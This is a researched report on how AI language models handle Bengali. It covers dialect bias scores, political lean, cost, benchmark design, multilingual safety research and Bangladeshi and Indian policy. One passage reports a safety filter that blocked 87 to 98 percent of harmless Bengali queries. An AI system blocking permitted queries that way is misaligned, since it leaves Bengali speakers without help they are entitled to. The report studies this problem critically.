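All of this concerns standard Bengali, which many people learn at school and don't speak at home. In *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (2026), Sami, Sumit and colleagues asked 19 open-weight models the same 400 questions in standard Bengali and nine regional dialects. An AI model drafted the questions, on topics including technology, business and health, and native speakers of each dialect corrected the translations.

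A second AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared each model's answer to a dialect question with its answer to the standard version. It awarded up to 3 points for understanding the question, 2.5 for accuracy, 2 for completeness, 1.5 for clarity and 1 for suitable length. Human annotators rechecked its low-confidence verdicts. A score of 10 means the model answered the dialect question as well as the standard one.

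The average was 7.68 for Tangail, a dialect close to the standard, and 5.44 for Chittagong, which is so different that speakers of standard Bengali only partly understand it. The other seven dialects fell in between. Some models performed much better than others.

| Model | Chittagong | Tangail |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20 billion parameters | 8.32 | 8.99 |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 5.12 | 8.59 |
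| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 7.74 | 9.35 |
| Qwen 3, 235 billion | 5.60 | 8.89 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 7.80 | 9.22 |
| DeepSeek R1, 32 billion | 1.20 | 5.43 |
| Average of all 19 models | 5.44 | 7.68 |

Two of the larger models did much worse on Chittagong than smaller ones from the same families. The scoring rules may be partly responsible. The researchers told the models to answer in standard Bengali, and any refusal or answer mainly in another script scored zero. If the larger gpt-oss model would otherwise have averaged 8.5 on Chittagong, zeros on 40 percent of the questions would be enough to bring it down to 5.1. A model could therefore score zero on a question it understood and answered correctly in English, though that answer wouldn't help someone who can't read English.

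Questions that asked what something is were the hardest, with an average of 5.68, compared with 7.60 for questions that asked for a name or number. A short question of this kind depends almost entirely on one term, so a model that misreads the term gets little help from the rest of the sentence.

The scores leave out errors that a model makes in both versions, so a model that gave the same wrong answer in standard Bengali and in the Sylhet dialect could appear unaffected by dialect. The scores also aren't compared with results from asking the same standard question twice, which would show how much answers vary anyway. A score of 9 may therefore mean no real loss. The difference between Chittagong and Tangail is harder to dismiss, since the same judge scored both in the same way.

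*5-Dialects-BN* (2026) also found that Chittagong diverged most from the standard. Its models did best on Rangpur, the closest to it of the five dialects, and Noakhali was between Chittagong and Barisal in difficulty. Sami and colleagues' averages put these four dialects in the same order.

Sami and colleagues attributed the pattern mostly to lack of exposure, which is close to what Diya said about detectors. They inferred this from the order of the dialects, without counting how much Chittagong text each model had been trained on. Lack of exposure is still the most likely explanation. People write these dialects much less than they speak them, and spelling isn't standardised, so a developer who wanted more examples would have trouble finding them.

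Many dialect speakers can switch to standard Bengali when they type. Poor performance on dialects would mainly affect people who can't switch easily and anyone who talks to a voice assistant. The 19 models tested included no closed commercial models, so the leading chatbots may do better. The best open models scored above 7 on the Chittagong dialect, which suggests that current methods can handle it.

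### Political leanings in Bengali text

A fluent answer can also be slanted. Das and colleagues gave GPT-4o 2,235 posts from online discussions of Bengali politics in March 2025 and asked it to reply in Bengali. They first told it only "You are a Bengali," then repeated the task with instructions to reply as a left-wing or right-wing Bengali, as a Muslim or Hindu, and as a Bangladeshi or Indian.

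Another model converted each reply into a list of 512 numbers, with similar numbers for replies with similar meanings. The researchers used these lists to measure the distance between replies. On average, the plain Bengali replies were closer to the left-wing ones than to the right-wing ones, and the difference was far too consistent to be chance.

The lean was also small. The reported probability and the number of posts imply an average difference of about a ninth of a standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve, the plain reply was closer to the left-wing version on about 54 or 55 percent of posts. Users would hardly notice this lean in one conversation, though it could matter over millions of conversations.

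The reference points are also GPT-4o's imitations of how left-wing and right-wing Bengalis write. If its right-wing persona was a caricature, that alone would put ordinary replies further from it. The researchers ran no English comparison, and earlier studies had found a left-leaning tendency in English too, so the result doesn't show that Bengali speakers get more biased answers than English speakers.

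The finding on religion bears more directly on Diya's complaint about Western assumptions. Replies written as a Muslim shifted towards the left-wing ones, while the Hindu, Bangladeshi and Indian versions showed no significant shift. In Western countries, left-wing parties often defend Muslims as a minority, but about 71 percent of Bengalis are Muslim and 28 percent are Hindu. Das and colleagues suggested that the model might have applied a Western association where it doesn't fit. They also suggested that postcolonial writing from Muslim-majority regions may overlap with left-wing ideas, and their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

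Das and colleagues also reported that posts about Indigenous peoples in Bangladesh tended to draw left-leaning replies. That result (*p* = 0.03) did not meet their own significance threshold of 0.01, so it deserves little weight.

### Cost and adoption

Companies commonly charge developers by the token, so inefficient tokenisation makes Bengali services more expensive to run. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, reports in *Building Safer AI for All Languages* that AI systems can be slower, less responsive to safeguards and up to five times as expensive in languages other than English. The fivefold figure is an upper limit for languages in general, not a measurement for Bengali.

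Suppose a health charity in Dhaka has $1,000 a month for a chatbot that would cost one cent per conversation in English. That would cover 100,000 English conversations. If Bengali took twice as many tokens, the budget would cover 50,000 conversations, and at five times as many, 20,000. Falling prices would help the charity and an English-language competitor equally.

Worse answers and higher costs may also put people off. Researchers at Microsoft used a statistical method called regression to try to separate the effect of language on AI use from that of factors such as income and internet access. They estimated that countries where low-resource languages predominate have a share of AI users roughly 20 percent smaller than those other factors would predict. The difference is relative, so a country with an expected share of 15 percent would have 12 percent.

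The estimate is plausible, but a comparison between countries can't establish that language caused the whole difference. Countries with low-resource languages may also have fewer office jobs, less advertising by AI companies or fewer ways to pay for a subscription, and a regression can adjust only for what researchers have measured. The comparison also treats each country as a unit. Some people in Bangladesh use chatbots comfortably in English and others speak only Chittagonian, so a national average can't show how far each group's use falls short. The figure also doesn't show whether people stay away because the answers are poor, because local companies offer few products in their language, or because they have never tried a chatbot.

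In Bangladesh, lack of internet access is probably still a larger obstacle than poor model performance in Bengali. More than half the population was offline in 2023, so even a perfect Bengali chatbot would not have helped them.

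## What should AI developers and platforms do about it?

Most of Diya's recommendations are for social media platforms. In her February 2024 op-ed, she asked for a "technology-agnostic" policy on manipulated media, under which platforms would act on the harm a post could do, regardless of how it was made. A forged photocard that might start a riot would get the same treatment whether someone made it with an AI image generator or a basic photo editor.

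This rule would be harder to apply than the ones she criticised. Software can try to detect whether AI made an image, but judging harm takes someone who can read the Bengali and knows what is happening where the post is spreading. Diya noted that cheapfakes range from satire to harmful misrepresentation, and a reviewer who barely knows the language will struggle to tell one from the other. Without more Bengali-speaking reviewers, a harm-based rule could lead to more of the arbitrary enforcement she complained about.

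She also asked platforms to be careful with labels and watermarks (hidden signals in a file that software can read). She wrote that introducing them "bluntly" could endanger the privacy of a political dissident who made the content, so any disclosure method has to protect information that could identify the creator. A watermark that only identifies the content as AI-made would probably meet that requirement, but one that also records the account and the time could help the police find whoever made a satirical video of a minister.

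Third, she asked platforms to be "intentional" about risks particular to global-majority communities when they write their policies. This is the vaguest of her recommendations, since she didn't propose a procedure for it.

The fourth is her call in the WIRED interview to fund trusted news outlets and civil society organisations, when she thought money was going "more into detection". She wanted funders to redirect their money, so citing her as simply asking for better detectors would misrepresent her. A trusted newsroom can deal with cheapfakes and false denials as well as deepfakes. But journalists still need some way to check a suspicious recording, so the best split probably includes some money for detection.

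CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, quotes a similar complaint from Disha Verma about a "glaring lack of funds" for critical work on AI. CIVICUS lists her employer as the "Global Tech Institute", probably a mistake for Diya's organisation.

None of this is a request for AI developers to test their models in Bengali. The institute's 2026 submission to the UN dialogue comes closest. CADE's summary of it lists support for multilingual benchmarks, regional AI audit units, and mandatory disclosure of testing conditions and limitations, including "failure rates disaggregated by language and gender". Disclosure is the most demanding of these for companies, because a developer could support a benchmark without publishing its own Bengali score.

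### What a good Bengali test requires

The cheapest way to make a Bengali test is to translate an English one. An English ethics test might include this invented question: "Karim had a very good year but gave nothing to charity. Did he do anything wrong?" The correct answer in the key is no, because charity is optional.

A translator might use *dan*, a general Bengali word for giving. The answer key would still be reasonable, but the item would test nothing specific to Bengali speakers. If the translator chose *zakat*, the yearly payment that Islam requires of Muslims whose wealth is above a threshold, the right answer for an observant Muslim would be yes. The answer key would still be no, so a model would lose a mark for treating zakat as required and gain one for treating it as optional.

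Native speakers can write benchmark items about local distinctions and customs. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) describes BengaliMoralBench, for which 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items. Some cover the difference between zakat and voluntary charity, and others etiquette during load-shedding, the planned power cuts familiar in Bangladesh.

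Even an accurately translated test can cover the wrong topics. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in much of the West, so a health test translated from English may leave out questions that Indian patients would ask about it. For a test suite called Samiksha, Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Indian community health workers, who told them which terms people use and how long they like answers to be.

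Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of which test safety. They scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on up to nine features. The safety benchmarks scored highest on reporting results by language and lowest on covering dialects and code-mixing.

| Feature | Average score of the 27 safety benchmarks (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Results reported by language | 1.44 |
| Items that originate in the language | 1.07 |
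| Checks for wrongly blocked harmless content | 0.93 |
| Harm categories drawn from local life | 0.81 |
| Involvement of the community | 0.78 |
| Dialects and code-mixing | 0.44 |

Eighteen of the 27 covered only the standard written form of a language, and just seven focused on low-resource languages. When a second reviewer rescored 12 of the 37 benchmarks, the two reviewers agreed exactly on only 51 percent of the scores, so small differences in the table mean little. Mustafa and Wu acknowledge that nobody has shown that better benchmarks lead to better moderation.

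Checking for wrongly blocked content is very important in Bengali. One study in the review tested a filter that blocks text with high perplexity, on the assumption that attacks on a model tend to look strange. It blocked 87 percent of harmless Bengali queries and 98 percent of harmless code-mixed ones. The filter would have scored as very safe on a benchmark that counted only harmful answers.

Developers also have to publish scores for each language, because an average can hide a very low score in one language. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reanalysed harmlessness scores for several early chatbots in ten languages. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69 out of 100 but scored 18 in Bengali.

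*How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* (Mukherjee and Mathew, 2026) proposes one way to report the difference. Suppose a platform's software catches 90 percent of harmful English posts and 72 percent of harmful Bengali ones. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.8. If the software also wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless English posts and 6 percent of harmless Bengali ones, the same division gives 0.33. The platform's score is the lower result, 0.33, where 1 would mean equal treatment. Software that was equally bad in both languages would also score 1, so platforms should publish the underlying rates too.

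Safety research on language models has mostly focused on English. Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at major computational linguistics venues and discarded the 28 percent that were not about the safety of language models. By their counts, English-only papers made up six of seven in 2020 and 118 of 153, or about 77 percent, in 2024, so English dominated throughout but its share did not clearly rise. They describe a growing gap because English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, but the whole field also grew enormously in that time. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied.

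They found a similar pattern among companies. Of 24 top-ranked models with published technical reports, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five reports described safety training and testing in several languages.

### More data and money from large developers

Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, want model providers to report which languages they support and how well each model performs in them. They also want funders to pay for open test sets, long-term work by human annotators and computing power for researchers who lack it. These proposals suit their employer, Cohere, an AI company that develops multilingual models, but their argument doesn't depend on the company's interests.

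They think the gap could widen by itself. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and use models to grade the results. Both methods work less well in languages that existing models handle badly. Human contributors can break this cycle, but organising them is difficult. In Cohere's Aya project, which covered 101 languages, power cuts ended some volunteers' meetings early, and a group of 35 Burmese volunteers stopped contributing when civil war broke out.

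Collecting more text can also bring in bad data. Global Voices points out that some of the websites developers scrape for text in smaller languages are full of machine-translation errors. This is probably less of a problem for Bengali than for a language with only a few thousand web pages, but a developer who doubled its Bengali text by scraping could still teach a model to repeat such errors.

Cost is the usual objection. At an event at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Ankur Vora of the Gates Foundation said that "the markets are broken" because companies invest in English and Mandarin, where they expect a return, but not in thousands of other languages. He concluded that funders should pay for language resources as public goods, according to Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026).

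The argument works better for model building than for testing. One benchmark project in Mustafa and Wu's review paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt its items. If each item took half an hour to write and check, a 3,000-item Bengali test would cost about $28,000 to $81,000 at those rates. A large AI company could easily afford that, though a university in Dhaka might struggle to. Bengali is also not a small market by number of speakers.

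Mukherjee and Mathew suggest that platforms that can't do everything at once start with communities that are vulnerable, rely heavily on the platform and get poor service from its AI. Bangladesh before an election would presumably rank high. Mukherjee and Mathew don't say how to weigh these factors, so a platform could choose weights that justify the spending it already planned.

Another objection is that general progress will close the gap without special effort. Mahfuz, Dey and colleagues ask in *Too Late to Train, Too Early To Use* whether Bengali needs its own large model, given how much English-oriented models improve with each generation. The objection is strong for exam-style questions. A Bengali model would also struggle to catch up, even with plenty of text, because the big developers build each model with tools and lessons from the previous one.

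The argument that progress will close the gap is weaker for safety because, as Banerjee and colleagues argue, safety training doesn't reliably transfer between languages. Outsiders also can't tell whether the gap has closed unless someone publishes the Bengali results, which is a good argument for the disclosure rule the Tech Global Institute proposed.

### Small models built by communities

Aindriya Barua, who created ShhorAI, a hate-speech detection tool for Indian languages, thinks scale is the wrong goal. In BehanBox's *The Biases And Blinkers Of Big Tech’s Language Models*, Barua argues that most industry problems need only a modest model trained for one task. Barua built ShhorAI without the specialised chips that large models require. Volunteers from marginalised communities helped build its dataset and decided what counted as hate speech, and Barua sent them regular updates on what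 the project had collected.

Barua's team gathered 50,000 comments that platforms had left online and judged about half to be hate speech. The platforms had therefore missed or tolerated roughly 25,000 hateful comments. Because the team was looking for hate speech, its share of the sample isn't an estimate of how common it is online.

This approach is persuasive for moderation. A small model can learn one community's insults, and its builders can correct it when the slang changes. But it can't explain a medical prescription or help a student with physics, so Bengali speakers who want a general assistant would still depend on a large model. Local ownership doesn't guarantee local knowledge either. Leki Choden, a technology practitioner in Bhutan, told BehanBox that her company's chatbot lacked many local terms, such as *bangchung*, a small woven bamboo basket.

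Choden also raised the problem of consent. Communities ask who owns the recordings and stories they contribute, whether a company can build a commercial product from them and how to get them removed, and she said the industry had "no good answers yet". Removal is especially hard once a developer has trained a model on the material. UNDP says that in its Local Language Accelerators, which support local language projects in countries including Mexico and Namibia, communities and other local stakeholders decide on data ownership and revenue sharing. This seems fairer than scraping, but it may conflict with calls for open datasets, which anyone can copy, including the companies that communities are worried about.

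### Models backed by the state

Bangladesh's draft National AI Policy for 2026–2030 proposes a state-led national Bengali language model and makes "digital sovereignty" a core principle, according to DigiBanglaTech's *AI Autonomy or Algorithmic Dependence* (2026). The op-ed supports the idea but reports that Bangladesh ranked 73rd of 76 countries for capacity in shared data centres and that only about 30 percent of rural people used the internet.

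India is spending more. BehanBox puts the BharatGen initiative at close to 12 billion rupees (roughly $130 million) for models in 22 official languages, including Bengali. An equal split would give each language about $6 million, which could fund a lot of recording and labelling but not the training of a separate model to rival the leading ones. Bangladeshis could benefit from BharatGen's work on Bengali, though a model trained mainly on data from West Bengal might do poorly on Bangladeshi law or the Sylhet dialect.

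Choden worries most that digitisation will flatten a language spoken differently across many valleys into "one 'official' digital version". A national model is particularly open to this criticism, because a ministry has to choose a standard spelling and vocabulary, and younger speakers may adjust their usage to suit the model. Bangladesh could reduce the risk by paying for recordings in Chittagong, Noakhali and Sylhet and publishing a separate score for each dialect.

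State control also creates a political risk, because a government that owns the national model can influence how the model answers questions about that government. Nova Ahmed, a language technology researcher in Bangladesh, told BehanBox that independent regulators should make sure such projects don't become a way of exercising power over languages.

Better moderation software carries a similar danger, whoever builds it. A tool that can recognise coded insults in a Bengali dialect can also recognise coded criticism of a prime minister. The institute's UN submission lists both AI-enabled surveillance and the exclusion of low-resource languages as concerns, and reducing the exclusion could make the surveillance worse. Platforms should still improve Bengali moderation, but they should limit who can use the tools and tell the public when a government asks for access.

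### What companies and governments had done by late 2026

AI developers made their clearest promise at the India AI Impact Summit. Bhatia and colleagues report that the New Delhi Frontier Model Voluntary Commitments made there include evaluating models in multiple languages. They worry that these nonbinding commitments could become a "box-checking exercise" unless independent researchers run tests and companies publish their results.

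Governments have started some testing of their own. Singapore worked with partner institutes across nine countries on a red teaming exercise in November and December 2024. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, calls it the first multicultural and multilingual AI safety exercise focused on the Asia-Pacific. The Indian government has also supported the launch of a Global South AI Safety Research Network. At the launch, Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission said that developers and researchers still assessed most models with mainly English benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*.

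Much of the new language funding announced at the February summit was for Africa. Britain backed work on more than 40 African languages and a public computing cluster at the University of Cape Town, and Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced a fund called Lingua Africa. For Asia, Britain announced an observatory, a network for research and responsible AI governance. The network is useful, but it won't by itself produce a Bengali dataset.

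Bangladesh has had a project to build Bengali tools since 2016. Its budget grew from 1.59 billion taka to 8.55 billion (roughly $70 million), according to DigiBanglaTech's *Bangla AI Boost*, and the project has produced speech recognition, a spell checker and software that reads printed text. A feasibility study for a large language model was under way in late 2025. That December the government launched two AI platforms, Anirban and Kagoj.ai. DigiBanglaTech's *Bangla Breakthrough* reports that officials promised to release Anirban's source code and to collect 10,000 minutes of speech, about 167 hours, from each indigenous language community. The national AI policy was still a draft in March 2026.

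Volunteers began work even without a large state budget. Recent graduates founded Bengali.AI in 2017 and started by collecting examples of Bengali numerals for software to recognise, according to The Business Standard's *Bengali.AI*.

At the UN dialogue in July 2026, the Tech Global Institute was one of several organisations pressing for better multilingual AI. CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger focus on linguistic diversity* describes another submission, which proposed shared repositories of multilingual tests so that each country wouldn't have to build its own. Participants also discussed poorer countries' lack of capacity, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That discussion doesn't oblige any company to publish its failure rate in Bengali.
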